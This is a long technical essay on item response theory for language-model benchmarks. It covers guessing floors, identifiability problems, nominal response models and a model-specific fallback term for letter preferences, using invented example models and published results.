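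The abilities and each item's numbers are unknown, so the software estimates them together. For any set of values, the formula gives the probability of every 1 and 0 in the matrix. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, and the software searches for the values that maximize it. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that answers are independent given ability and the item's numbers.

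Under the 1PL, a respondent's total score determines its estimated ability, so two models with 220 right answers always get the same estimate. Under the larger versions, the estimate also depends on which items they got right. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that both scored 83.3% on Winogrande but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because one did better on the harder items. Different estimates at equal accuracy are therefore common and aren't a sign of a fallback.

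### One floor for every respondent

A simple interpretation of the 3PL is that a respondent knows the answer with probability *p* and otherwise guesses correctly with probability *c*. The probability of a correct answer is then *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the earlier accuracy formula applied to a single item. But San Martín, del Pino and De Boeck (2005), in *IRT Models for Ability-based Guessing*, point out that the same formula results if respondents guess first and work on the item only when the guess is wrong, or if they do both at once. A good fit therefore doesn't establish that anyone guessed after failing to find the answer.

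The 3PL also gives each item a single floor that applies to all respondents. On an item that neither invented model can solve, Model U has a 25% chance of success, while Model C's chance is 100% if the correct answer is C and 0% otherwise. If most models in the table guess evenly, the fitted floor will be about 0.25 and Model C's successes will look like ordinary luck.

*Estimation of Person Ability under Rapid and Effortful Responding* uses someone who always picks the same one of five options as its example of purely random guessing. This is reasonable when the aim is to correct an ability estimate, but it doesn't distinguish a fixed habit from guessing evenly among all five options.

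A habit does affect the floors if many respondents share it. Suppose 40% of the weak models in a table always answer A and the rest guess evenly. The floor will be 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55 on items whose correct answer is A, and 0.15 on the others. An evaluator who averages the fitted floors by the letter of the correct answer would see the gap, but it wouldn't show which models have the habit.

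Floors also differ from chance for reasons unrelated to answer letters. San Martín and colleagues suggest that attractive distractors may explain low floors and partial knowledge may explain high ones.

### Guessing that varies between respondents

Both explanations suggest that abler respondents guess better. San Martín and colleagues built this into a model they call the 1PL-AG, for ability-based guessing:

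P = σ(θ − *b*) + [1 − σ(θ − *b*)] × σ(αθ + γ)

The last factor is the chance that a guess succeeds. It depends on γ, a number specific to each item, and α, which measures how much ability helps with guessing. If α is 0, every respondent has the same chance of guessing a given item correctly. If α is 0.2 and a respondent of average ability guesses correctly 25% of the time, a respondent with ability −2 does so 18% of the time and one with ability 2 does so 33% of the time.

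San Martín and colleagues fitted the model to Chilean national tests of tenth-graders, using four samples of 2,000 students per subject. In Language, α was about a fifth and clearly above zero in all four samples. In Mathematics, it was significant in only one sample, at 0.087. They suggest that students are more likely to have useful partial knowledge in reading comprehension than in mathematics, where problems are closer to all or nothing. A drawback of the model is that the chance of a successful guess falls toward zero at very low ability. They accept this as an approximation or as a sign that the weakest students are the most easily misled.

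The 1PL-AG therefore describes educated guessing, which the definition of a fallback excludes. Models U and C both guess correctly a quarter of the time on average, whatever their ability, so α would be the same for both.

Another approach gives each respondent its own guessing parameter. *Modeling person guessing as a random effect* compares this approach with the 3PL on simulated data. With 500 respondents and 6 items, the typical error in estimated difficulty was 1.446 for the 3PL and 0.274 for the model with individual guessing parameters. The 3PL greatly underestimated how difficult the items were. Because the simulated respondents differed in how well they guessed, the comparison shows how much error comes from ignoring such differences, but not how often they occur in real data.

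*A Psychometric Analysis of Raven's Colored Progressive Matrices* (Antoniou, Alkhadim and colleagues, 2022) estimated personal guessing rates for 1,127 Greek children on a picture-matching test with six options per item, where chance is 16.7%. The average rate was 23.3% on the easiest of the three forms, 16.4% on the middle one and 9.3% on the hardest. The paper interprets the 23.3% as informed guessing by children who could rule out some options.

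A personal guessing rate measures how often a model's guesses succeed, not which options the model picks. On a balanced key, the rate is 25% for both Model C and Model U, so it can't be used to find Model C.

### Why floors are hard to estimate

Only respondents who are weak relative to an item provide much information about its floor, and most tables contain few of them. In *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026), 92.4% of the sample got one item right. Too few respondents near the bottom of the scale failed it, so its estimated floor followed the prior, the analyst's assumption about which floors are plausible. Adding respondents helps, but adding other items doesn't, because each item has its own floor. When more than about 90% of respondents get an item right, the paper recommends fixing the floor at one over the number of options or leaving it out.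 The paper's own model uses a slightly different curve from the ordinary 3PL, but the paper found that the 3PL's floor depended on the prior even more.

An item's guessing floor is hard to estimate from a small number of weak language models. If 20 models can only guess on an item with a true floor of 0.25, the share that answer correctly has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the data would be compatible with floors from roughly 0.05 to 0.45. With 100 such models, the standard error would still be over 4 points.

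Without weak respondents, an item with a floor can be hard to tell from an item with no floor but a different discrimination and difficulty. The 3PL item in the second table has a difficulty of 1, a discrimination of 1.5 and a floor of 0.25. A 2PL item with a difficulty of 0.45, a discrimination of 1.15 and no floor has success rates within about 3 percentage points of the 3PL item's at every ability from 0 to 2. At an ability of −2.5, however, the success rate is 25% on the 3PL item and 3% on the 2PL item. *On the Identifiability of 3- and 4-Parameter Item Response Theory Models* reviews this problem and notes that poorly estimated floors can also make the difficulty estimates inaccurate.

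Unlike these problems, non-identifiability can't be solved with more data. A parameter is non-identifiable if different values of it predict exactly the same data, so even an unlimited sample couldn't distinguish them. Some cases are harmless. Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so analysts choose a convention. For instance, Land and Bikel (2026) pull the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*.

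The floor has a more serious version of the problem. *Linking Item Response Model Parameters* gives a short proof for the case in which all items have the same discrimination. With *a* set to 1, the 3PL can be rewritten as

P = (e<sup>θ</sup> + *c*e<sup>*b*</sup>)/(e<sup>θ</sup> + e<sup>*b*</sup>)

If we add a constant to e<sup>θ</sup> for every respondent and subtract the same constant from e<sup>*b*</sup> and *c*e<sup>*b*</sup> for every item, every probability stays the same, because the constant cancels in both the numerator and the denominator. The table shows an example with one item, two respondents and a constant of 1.

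| | Original values | Changed values |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of the weaker respondent | 0 | 0.69 |
| Ability of the stronger respondent | 1.39 | 1.61 |
| Difficulty of the item | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| Floor of the item | 0.25 | 0 |
| Weaker respondent's chance of success | 40% | 40% |
| Stronger respondent's chance of success | 62.5% | 62.5% |

A guessing floor of 0.25 and no floor predict the same results here. The floors can be changed across a whole test without changing the predicted results, as long as no item's floor becomes negative.

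San Martín, González and Tuerlinckx (2015), in *On the Unidentifiability of the Fixed-Effects 3PL Model*, proved that the item parameters of the full 3PL, with separate discriminations and a free ability for each respondent, are not identified and have no empirical interpretation. Extra assumptions can help. *Identification of the 1PL Model with Guessing Parameter* shows that, without discriminations and with an unrestricted distribution of abilities, fixing one item's difficulty and floor at zero identifies the other items' parameters. More often, analysts assume that abilities are normally distributed, or they simplify the floors. *Measuring visual ability in linguistically diverse populations* gave all items the same floor after separate floors caused estimation problems. Any such assumption affects the fitted floor, so a value of 0.25 may come partly from the analyst's choices.

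### Floors fitted to language models

Li, Tang and colleagues built ATLAS, a system that estimates a language model's ability from a few dozen well-chosen items instead of a whole benchmark. They fitted the item curves to results from thousands of models on a public leaderboard and compared the 3PL with the 2PL. The table shows each version's average error, in percentage points, in predicting a model's full-benchmark accuracy from a short test, and how many items that test needed at the strictest precision setting.

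| Benchmark | 3PL error | 3PL items | 2PL error | 2PL items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 2.3 | 48 | 4.9 | 61 |
| ARC | 3.2 | 89 | 6.8 | 135 |
| HellaSwag | 2.0 | 41 | 3.5 | 81 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 | 70 | 3.6 | 100 |
| Winogrande | 4.8 | 70 | 2.5 | 198 |

The guessing floor was clearly useful on TruthfulQA, where the 3PL also gave better estimates of ability. On the other four benchmarks, the 2PL's ability estimates were slightly closer to those from the full set of items, but it used more items. These results don't track how easy the items are to guess. The four benchmarks include both GSM8K, whose mathematics problems have no options, and Winogrande, which has two options per item, so guesses succeed half the time. On Winogrande, the 2PL also predicted accuracy better, though with nearly three times as many items.

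Li, Tang and colleagues warn against interpreting the floor as random guessing. For language models, it may also reflect preferences among answers, the conventions of the prompt, how the software picks each word, memorized items or learned shortcuts. A fallback is one possible cause, but we can't tell from the fitted number which cause is responsible. They also removed the weakest 0.1% of models because their near-zero scores made the 3PL unstable. That is only a handful of models, but the information about floors comes from weak models.

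Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested whether estimates of the floor, or guessing parameter, are repeatable. They gave about 100 models with under 20 billion parameters two translated benchmarks, MGSM (mathematics problems in 11 languages) and Global MMLU (7 languages), and fitted each language separately. When they randomly split the 102 models tested on MGSM in half, the floors estimated from the two halves had an average rank correlation of 0.71 within a language. Between languages, the correlation fell to 0.35 on MGSM and 0.36 on Global MMLU. The correlation between languages was about 0.5 for difficulty and 0.1 for discrimination. Dhar and colleagues therefore see some consistency in the guessing parameter across languages, less than in difficulty but more than in discrimination.

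The stability of the floors within a language is weak evidence of a guessing habit, because the researchers measured it on MGSM, where models write out a number instead of choosing from a list. Something other than picking a letter must make those floors repeatable. An item's estimated floor may depend mostly on its overall easiness and the analyst's prior, which are the same for both halves. On Global MMLU, a shared letter habit could contribute to the agreement between languages if the translations keep the options in the same order. Averaging the floors by the letter of the correct answer, separately for each language, would test this.

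Using estimated floors to select items can also make a benchmark worse. Dhar and colleagues used the item parameters to select the most informative half of the Global MMLU items, then checked whether that half ranked unseen models in the same order as the full set. The rank correlation was 0.78 when they selected by difficulty and discrimination and 0.69 when they also used the floor. On MGSM, adding the floor made no difference.

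Land and Bikel used the 4PL to find wrong answer keys, fitting it to 114 models' results on about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Abler models are usually more likely to match an item's key, but they match a wrong key less often because they choose the correct answer instead. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item's curve twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1, so that the curve rises with ability, and once with it fixed at 0, so that the curve falls. They flagged the item if the falling curve fitted better. GPT-5.4 labelled 95% of the 200 items with the strongest signal as having wrong keys, based on several strong models' judgments.

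Land and Bikel let the floor vary freely because it can fall below chance when a distractor attracts many models. Fixing it at chance harmed the detection of wrong keys more than any other change they made to the limits on the item parameters. Chance therefore poorly describes how weak models behave on many real items. If weak models guess and strong ones converge on a plausible distractor, the curve for right-or-wrong data falls as ability rises, just as it does when the key is wrong. Land and Bikel say that response data cannot separate the two cases, so a person has to read the flagged items.

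### The proof for Models U and C

A similar limit applies to fallbacks and can be proved exactly. Suppose Models U and C know the same items and each takes the test once. The test-maker places each item's correct answer at one of *K* positions at random, regardless of the item's difficulty and the positions of the other correct answers.

Both models score 1 on the items they know. On an item it doesn't know, Model U picks a position at random, so it is right with probability 1/*K* wherever the correct answer is. Model C is right only if the test-maker placed the correct answer at C, which also has probability 1/*K*. Successes on different items are independent for Model U because its guesses are independent, and for Model C because the placements of the correct answers are independent.

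Take any particular pattern of right and wrong answers on the *m* unknown items, and let *r* be the number of right answers in it. Both models produce that pattern with probability

(1/*K*)<sup>*r*</sup> × (1 − 1/*K*)<sup>*m* − *r*</sup>

With three unknown four-option items, for example, the probability of right, wrong, right is 1/4 × 3/4 × 1/4, or 3/64. Model U gets this pattern when only its first and third guesses are correct, and Model C gets it when C is the correct answer to only the first and third items.

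Each possible row of scores has the same probability for both models, so anything an evaluator computes from the row also has the same distribution for both. This applies to accuracy, estimated ability, a personal guessing rate and a count of unexpected successes on hard items. Neither a more elaborate statistical model nor more items can help distinguish the two. The proof also covers every other fallback distribution, because each one succeeds with probability 1/*K* when the correct answers are placed at random.

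The result is an average over possible placements of the correct answers. On any one test, a second run would reproduce Model C's row exactly, while Model U's scores would change on about 90 of its 240 unknown items. Repeated runs can therefore rule out Model U, but they can't confirm a letter habit, because a model that always takes its most probable answer would also repeat itself, even if its choices were scattered over the letters.

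Exact balance also makes a small difference. If the test-maker randomly assigns exactly 100 correct answers to each letter, the placements are no longer fully independent, and Model C's total typically varies by about four items from one shuffle to the next, compared with about seven for Model U. The evaluator can't see this difference in variation from a single test, which gives only one total.

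The proof also compares one row at a time and assumes that the other models in the table have no letter habits. Two models that always answer C will be right and wrong together on every item that neither knows, while two even guessers will agree in this way on 62.5% of such items. Unusually high agreement could therefore come from a shared habit, but it could also come from shared training data, since Land and Bikel note that models with related training give correlated answers. The evaluator needs to know which letter was correct on each item to distinguish these explanations.

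### What a skewed key or the key positions add

If the answer key is skewed, the two models no longer have the same distribution of scores. Suppose 40% of the correct answers are at C and 20% at each of the other letters, among both the known and the unknown items. Model C now gets 96 of its 240 unknown items right, and Model U still gets about 60. Model C's accuracy is 64% and its personal guessing rate is 40%, compared with 55% and 25% for Model U.

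The scores alone still don't explain the difference, because a model that can rule out one option on some items and two on others would also guess correctly about 40% of the time. The 1PL would give Model C a higher ability. A key that is balanced overall but puts more of the hard items' answers at C has a similar effect, because Model C succeeds surprisingly often on those items.

Adding the position of the correct answer to the analysis separates the models even when the key is balanced. The evaluator replaces the shared floor with a separate guessing rate for each model *m* and each key position *i*:

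P = σ(θ<sub>*m*</sub> − *b*) + [1 − σ(θ<sub>*m*</sub> − *b*)] × *g*<sub>*m*</sub>(*i*)

*g* is 0.25 at all four positions for Model U, while for Model C it is 1 at C and 0 elsewhere. The evaluator can find these values from the scores and the answer key, without knowing which letters the model chose.

If the fallback ignores item content, *g* is the fallback distribution, so its four values must add up to 1. Fixing the sum at 1 removes much of the difficulty in estimating floors, because the average guessing rate is then 25% and only its variation by position remains to be estimated. Leaving the sum free makes the rates harder to estimate but provides a rough check on whether the fallback ignores content. A total well above 1 suggests that the model was ruling out options, and one well below 1 suggests that distractors were misleading it.

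A constant preference for a letter would need a different formula that adds the bonus for each position to θ<sub>*m*</sub> − *b*, so that it affects every answer. An evaluator should fit both versions, since Ali's comparison didn't fully support either.

Land and Bikel found an unusual model by comparing scores across groups of items in much the same way. One reward model, a system trained to score other models' replies, agreed with the key on 78% of the preference items they had flagged as probably wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. They suggest that it may have seen the benchmark data in training or been tuned too closely to the benchmark. The anomaly was not visible in the model's overall accuracy and appeared only when they analyzed the flagged items separately.

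Comparing guessing rates across key positions can detect a weak preference only if the benchmark is large enough. On the invented test, each position has 60 unknown items, so each of Model U's guessing rates has a standard error of at least 5.6 percentage points. Model C's rates of 100% and 0% would be unmistakable, but a model that picks C 30% of the time would look the same as Model U. On MMLU, with the same share of unknown items, the standard error would be about 1 point, and the same preference would be detectable.

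## Models of which wrong option is chosen

A weak letter preference is easier to detect from the chosen letters than from right-or-wrong scores. On the invented test, Model U's guessing rate at each letter has a standard error of at least 5.6 percentage points when estimated from right-or-wrong scores. If an evaluator knew which 240 items Model U had guessed, they could use all 240 chosen letters to estimate each letter's share, and the standard error would fall to 2.8 points.

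In practice, the evaluator doesn't know which answers were guesses, and a language model may also choose C too often because tempting wrong answers are there. Psychometricians have modeled how tempting each option is since the 1970s, and a 2026 statistical model also accounts for each language model's habits when guessing. Separating these habits from the effect of tempting options is difficult.

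### Bock's nominal response model

Bock (1972), in *Estimating item parameters and latent ability when responses are scored*, gave every option its own curve. Thissen and Cai, in *Nominal Categories Models*, describe the result, the nominal response model, as a design for responses with no predetermined order. Each option *k* has a slope *a*<sub>*k*</sub> and an intercept *c*<sub>*k*</sub>, and a respondent with ability θ chooses it with probability

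P(*k*) = exp(*a*<sub>*k*</sub>θ + *c*<sub>*k*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*h*</sub> exp(*a*<sub>*h*</sub>θ + *c*<sub>*h*</sub>)

The sum *a*<sub>*k*</sub>θ + *c*<sub>*k*</sub> is the option's logit. The intercept *c*<sub>*k*</sub> sets the option's appeal at average ability, where θ is 0, and the slope *a*<sub>*k*</sub> sets how that appeal changes as ability rises. Only differences between the options' logits affect the choice probabilities, so analysts usually make an item's slopes add up to zero, and its intercepts too.

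In an invented item whose correct answer is A, the slopes for options A to D are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, and the intercepts are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and −1.

| Ability | A (correct) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 26.6% | 72.4% |
| −2 | 3.6% | 9.7% | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| 0 | 35.3% | 35.3% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 71.3% | 26.2% | 2.2% | 0.3% |

Right-or-wrong scoring gives zero for B, C or D, but in this model a respondent who chooses B probably has much higher ability than one who chooses D.

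As ability falls, the model predicts that nearly everyone will choose the option with the lowest slope, which is D in the first row. This is a weakness because respondents who know nothing about the subject would have no reason to agree on D.

### A hidden "don't know" state

Samejima (1979), in *A New Family of Models for the Multiple-Choice Item*, criticised this model for leaving out guessing, and the three-parameter model for leaving out distractors. Test writers include plausible distractors to attract examinees. Finding a wrong answer plausible takes some knowledge, so not every wrong answer is a random guess.

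Samejima combined the two ideas by adding a hidden state for examinees who neither solve the item nor find any distractor plausible. They guess evenly among the *K* options. If 0 labels the hidden state,

P(*k*) = [exp(*a*<sub>*k*</sub>θ + *c*<sub>*k*</sub>) + (1/*K*) exp(*a*<sub>0</sub>θ + *c*<sub>0</sub>)] / Σ<sub>*h*</sub> exp(*a*<sub>*h*</sub>θ + *c*<sub>*h*</sub>)

where the sum now includes the hidden state. Its slope is the lowest, so it takes over at low ability.

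Suppose the invented item has such a state, with a slope of −2 and an intercept of −1. At an ability of −4, 98% of respondents are in it, and 24% get the item right by guessing. At −2, the share who get it right drops to 20%, because some respondents now know enough to fall for a distractor. At 0, it is 35%. Samejima pointed out that if the data contain few of the weakest examinees, such a dip can look like a guessing floor below chance. That may be one reason Land and Bikel got better results when they let the floor fall below chance.

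Thissen and Steinberg later replaced the even split with shares *d*<sub>*k*</sub> that can differ between options and add up to 1. Kreitchmann, Abad and Ponsoda (2018), in *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions*, interpret each share as how plausible that option seems to people who don't know the answer.

de Ayala (2009), in *Application of the MC Model to a Science Test, MMLE, MULTILOG*, fitted this version to 1,799 examinees' answers to four science items. On one item, an estimated 24% of those who didn't know chose the first option, 29% the second (the correct one), 4% the third and 43% the fourth. The evidence for the extra detail was weak, however. The 20 additional parameters improved the fit by 29.1 on a chi-square scale, short of the 31.4 needed for significance, and a criterion that penalises extra parameters (BIC) favored the plain nominal model.

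For each item, the shares *d*<sub>*k*</sub> are the same for every respondent who doesn't know the answer. Like the guessing floor, they can show that many respondents favor the same letter, but not which respondents do. A single Model C among many respondents who guess evenly would hardly change them.

Kreitchmann and colleagues did add a respondent-level term, but for the tendency to leave items blank. In their model, a person who doesn't know the answer either omits the item, with a probability that depends on this tendency, or guesses according to the item's shares. In their simulations, estimates of the tendency were worse for abler respondents, who are seldom in doubt about an answer and so give little evidence of what they do when they don't know. A strong language model's fallback is hard to estimate for the same reason.

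Their application to TIMSS Advanced 2015, an international test, is more encouraging. In countries where students tended to omit mathematics items, students also tended to omit physics items, so the tendency seems not to depend on the test's content.

*Microstate Response Model* (2026) extends the idea of hidden states by applying the nominal model to the reasons behind a response, so the model can attribute the same right answer to knowledge or to a lucky guess.

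### Ruling options out

*The Nedelsky Model For Multiple Choice Items* (Bechger, Maris and colleagues, 2003) describes a respondent who rejects the distractors it recognizes as wrong, then guesses evenly among the remaining options. The chance of rejecting distractor *j* is σ(θ − ζ<sub>*j*</sub>), where ζ<sub>*j*</sub> measures how hard the option is to recognize as wrong. The respondent never rejects the correct answer.

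Suppose a respondent has an even chance of rejecting each of three distractors. It rejects none, one, two or all three with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, which leaves four, three, two or one options. Its chance of a right answer is therefore

1/8 × 1/4 + 3/8 × 1/3 + 3/8 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1 = 47%

The Nedelsky model describes partial knowledge well, but it can't describe a widespread misconception, because the correct answer is always the most likely choice.

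Bechger and colleagues also found that a record of the chosen option is at least as informative about ability as a right-or-wrong score. The two are equally informative when an item has only two options or when all the distractors are equally hard to reject. The most informative record would be the full list of rejected options, which tests normally don't collect.

An evaluator could represent a partly informed Model C by changing the second step so that the model picks C whenever C is still available. A model that answers this way would produce the mix of letters that rotation can leave unexplained. Bechger and colleagues allow uneven guessing in the second step, but the weights are again parameters of the item.

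| Model | Where a guess lands | What the guessing term belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Three-parameter logistic | Unknown, only its success counts | Item |
| Bock | No guessing | None |
| Samejima | Evenly over all options | Fixed in advance |
| Thissen and Steinberg | In shares *d*<sub>*k*</sub> | Item |
| Kreitchmann and colleagues | In shares *d*<sub>*k*</sub>, or nowhere if the person omits | Item for the shares, respondent for omitting |
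| Nedelsky | Evenly over the remaining options | Fixed in advance |
| LLM Nominal Response Model | According to a fallback vector | Respondent |

### The LLM Nominal Response Model, term by term

Fei and colleagues built the LLM Nominal Response Model in the last row. Its data are the probabilities that a language model gives to all the option letters, not just the letter it picks. For language model *j* and option *k* of item *i*, the part driven by ability is

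*u*<sub>*jik*</sub> = *s*<sub>*j*</sub>(*a*<sub>*ik*</sub>θ<sub>*j*</sub> + *c*<sub>*ik*</sub> + δ<sub>*jk*</sub>)

The first two terms in the brackets are the ordinary nominal logit. The position preference δ<sub>*jk*</sub> is model *j*'s constant bonus or penalty for position *k* on every item. A sharpness *s*<sub>*j*</sub> above 1 concentrates the model's probabilities, and one below 1 flattens them, without changing the order of the options. Without this term, differences in confidence between models that rank the options identically could distort their ability estimates.

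A gate then determines how much the fallback counts:

*G*<sub>*ji*</sub> = σ(*w* − κ(θ<sub>*j*</sub> − *b*<sub>*i*</sub>))

The difficulty *b*<sub>*i*</sub> is roughly the ability at which a respondent has an even chance of answering correctly. Fei and colleagues calculate it from the slopes and intercepts. The gate is always between 0 and 1, and it rises as difficulty increases relative to ability. All language models share the same *w* and κ, so two models of equal ability fall back to the same extent on a given item.

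The last ingredient is the fallback vector ρ<sub>*j*</sub>, which has one number for each position and belongs to model *j* alone. The logit that determines the final probability of option *k* is

(1 − *G*<sub>*ji*</sub>) *u*<sub>*jik*</sub> + *G*<sub>*ji*</sub> ρ<sub>*jk*</sub>

On the invented item, a language model with an ability of 1 has nominal logits of 1.5, 1, −0.5 and −2 for options A to D, which give the correct answer, A, a probability of 56% and C 8%. Adding a position preference of 0.3 for C and −0.1 for the others changes these to 54% and 11%. A sharpness of 2 then raises A to 71% and lowers C to 3%. A fallback vector of 3 for C and −1 for each other letter would, on its own, give C 95%.

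The table shows the final probabilities with the gate at 0.1 and 0.9. The other logits stay the same to isolate the gate's effect, although in a fitted model the gate would change only if ability or difficulty did. The "mixture" columns combine the same two sets of probabilities in a different way.

| Option | Ability alone | Fallback alone | Gate 0.1 | Gate 0.1, mixture | Gate 0.9 | Gate 0.9, mixture |
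|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 70.9% | 1.7% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 8.7% |
| B | 26.1% | 1.7% | 27.2% | 23.7% | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| C | 2.9% | 94.8% | 5.6% | 12.1% | 91.7% | 85.6% |
| D | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

In a mixture, the respondent uses the item's content on some occasions and guesses or follows a habit on the others, so the evaluator averages the probabilities from the two cases. Models U and C are mixtures, as is the know-or-guess model that Ali fitted to Llama 3.2. Fei and colleagues average the logits instead, so content and habit both influence every answer.

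The difference matters most for a strong habit. Suppose the fallback vector is 30 for C and −10 for each other letter, which makes C practically certain. With the gate at 0.1, the mixture would give C 13%, because the fallback can add at most 10 percentage points. The blend would give C 69%. A blend therefore can't represent a model that always answers C when it guesses but has no bias toward C otherwise, unless the gate is close to 0 or 1 on every item. For the same reason, a fitted fallback vector doesn't directly show how often a model picks each letter when it guesses.

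### How much the fallback term improves prediction

Fei and colleagues fitted their model to 189 language models and 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks. The items had between 2 and 10 options, and the language models ranged from 70 million parameters to recent systems such as DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Kimi-K2.6. In each of five rounds, they hid the answers for a fifth of the model-item pairs and predicted them from the rest. The table shows how often each version correctly predicted whether a hidden answer was right, and how often it correctly predicted which option was chosen.

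| Version | Right or wrong | Chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| Four-parameter logistic | 0.8232 | 0.6427 |
| Nominal response model, fitted to probabilities | 0.8161 | 0.6567 |
| LLM Nominal Response Model, full | 0.8395 | 0.7070 |
| Without the fallback (gate and vector) | 0.8380 | 0.7054 |
| Without the position preference | 0.8382 | 0.7056 |
| Without sharpness | 0.8383 | 0.7042 |

The fallback term improves the prediction of correctness by only 0.15 percentage points and the prediction of the chosen option by 0.16. These improvements are several times the variation between rounds, so they are probably real, but they amount to about 50 items per language model.

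Fei and colleagues describe the three additions as complementary, but the additions also seem to overlap a great deal. In their results, removing them one at a time lowers option accuracy by 0.16, 0.14 and 0.28 points, or 0.58 in total, while removing all three lowers it by 5.03. When one term is missing, the other two seem to make up for most of its effect. For instance, if a model picks A too often on hard items, the position preference can account for this by giving A a small bonus on every item. The published comparison doesn't include a version with both the position preference and the fallback removed, which would show how much the two contribute together.

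Letter habits may not account for all of the small gain. Removing the fallback also removes the gate, and the gate flattens the ability-driven logits on hard items regardless of what the fallback vector contains. A version that keeps the gate but sets every fallback vector to zero would separate the two effects.

A small average gain could come from much larger gains in a few models. If the whole 0.15-point gain came from ten of the 189 models, predictions for those ten would improve by an average of 2.8 points. Other studies have found letter preferences concentrated in a few models. Ali measured the largest pattern that remained in 24 models' right-or-wrong scores after accounting for overall skill. Removing the small Llama 3.2 model reduced the pattern's strength from 49.9 to 35.0, while removing any other single model left it between 47.1 and 52.4. In *Does a model's stated reason for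 rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026), one Llama 3.1 model likewise accounts for most of a letter bias in pooled results. Reporting the gain for each model separately would show whether the fallback term is especially helpful for models like these.

### What the wrong answers reveal

Fei and colleagues also measured how much the chosen distractor reveals about ability, using Fisher information (how precisely an answer locates a respondent on the ability scale). Recording which distractor a language model chose added 101% to the information in an average item, and the gain was positive on every benchmark. However, the calculation uses only the nominal part of their statistical model. A language model that defaults to C on items that are too hard for it reveals little about its ability by choosing C, so the true gain on those items is probably smaller.

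They then estimated the abilities of language models they had left out of the item fitting. Estimates from wrong answers alone had a rank correlation of 0.943 with estimates from all the data, compared with 0.979 for estimates from right-or-wrong scores alone. Forty-one well-chosen items produced a ranking similar to that from all 31,554.

Wrong answers can be this informative partly because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got an item wrong. Pairs agreed 60% of the time among 71 models on one public leaderboard, against 33% for random choices, and 42% of the time among 349 models on another, against 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a set of questions about Colombian law, models that failed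 an item chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Two models that always answered C would also agree on every item they both got wrong. But a preference for one letter should matter most among weak models, and Kim and colleagues found higher agreement among the more accurate ones. Tempting distractors or shared training data explain that finding better than a letter preference does.

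Fei and colleagues also compared the ability estimates with scores from Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' replies, for the 48 models that appeared in both. The rank correlation was 0.920, compared with 0.866 for raw accuracy and 0.885 for the four-parameter model. The plain nominal model did worse than raw accuracy, at 0.766 when fitted to probabilities and 0.831 when fitted to chosen letters. Recording the chosen option therefore improved this ranking only when the analysis also allowed for differences in how models respond. The comparison doesn't include a version without the fallback, so the improvement may come entirely from sharpness or the position preference.

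### One option order for every model

All 189 language models saw each item's options in the same order. On any one item, the letter C therefore always appears with the same text, and a high share of Cs could come from either the letter or the text. Only comparing models can separate the two. If one model picks C more often than others of similar ability across many items, the excess probably comes from that model.

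This method can't detect a preference that all the models share. Suppose every model gives C a bonus of 0.3. Without the fallback term, removing that bonus and adding 0.3 to the intercept of every item's C option leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. The data therefore can't distinguish 189 models that favor C from 31,554 items whose C options are slightly more tempting.

The same is true of a preference that changes steadily with ability. If weak models favor A and strong ones don't, lower slopes for all the A options would explain the data equally well. So without the fallback term, the position preference measures only how a model differs from the typical model of its ability.

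The fallback term changes this only indirectly. Because the gate varies from item to item, changing the item parameters can't exactly offset a change in a model's fallback vector. But separating the two then depends on the gate having the right shape and being the same for all models. If most weak models fell back on A, much of that shared habit could still be attributed to the items, as if their A options tempted weak models. *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model* (2009) describes a similar problem with the guessing floor, in which two researchers analyze the same test and only one concludes that the students guess.

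Including many near-copies of one model in the table would also make that model's wrong answers look typical. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection between them, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the items both got wrong.

The fallback vector also numbers positions from the top of the list, whether an item has four options or ten. A model that falls back on the last option would pick D on a four-option item and J on a ten-option item, and a single vector for all 14 benchmarks can't represent that. An evaluator who suspects this habit should fit items with different numbers of options separately.

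Fei and colleagues estimated position preferences statistically because reordering the options is expensive. They don't report the fitted vectors, and they report neither a check of the fallback vectors against reordered options nor a test on simulated answers with known vectors. The prediction test can't replace these checks, because the hidden answers came from the same option order as the rest. If the C options happened to be tempting, the fitted vectors could show a false preference for the letter C and still predict the hidden answers just as well.

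The missing check is to rotate the options and fit the model again. An evaluator would expect the position preferences and fallback vectors to stay with the letters, and the slopes and intercepts to move with the texts. Ali ran a comparable test on 500 MMLU questions. If the unexplained pattern came from content, each question would keep its place in the pattern after rotation. If it came from letters, each question would behave like the questions whose correct answer had the same letter before rotation as its own has now. The correlations were 0.60 to 0.64 with the letter and −0.06 to 0.16 with the question. This strongly supports a letter effect in those 24 models, but it doesn't validate the other study's fallback vectors.

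A simulation could test the vectors without any new model runs. The evaluator would generate answers for many models that guess evenly and a few that, like Model C, fall back on one letter, then check whether the fit recovers the letter for each of those few. On each item, a simulated model should either know the answer or use its fallback, because data generated from the blend itself wouldn't show how well the method works on such a mixture.

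### Probabilities at the first token

Fei and colleagues took the letter probabilities from the first token after the prompt, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. With this prompt, only 0.56% of the probability went to anything other than an option letter. When a service reported only the 20 most probable tokens, the researchers gave any missing letter a probability of zero.

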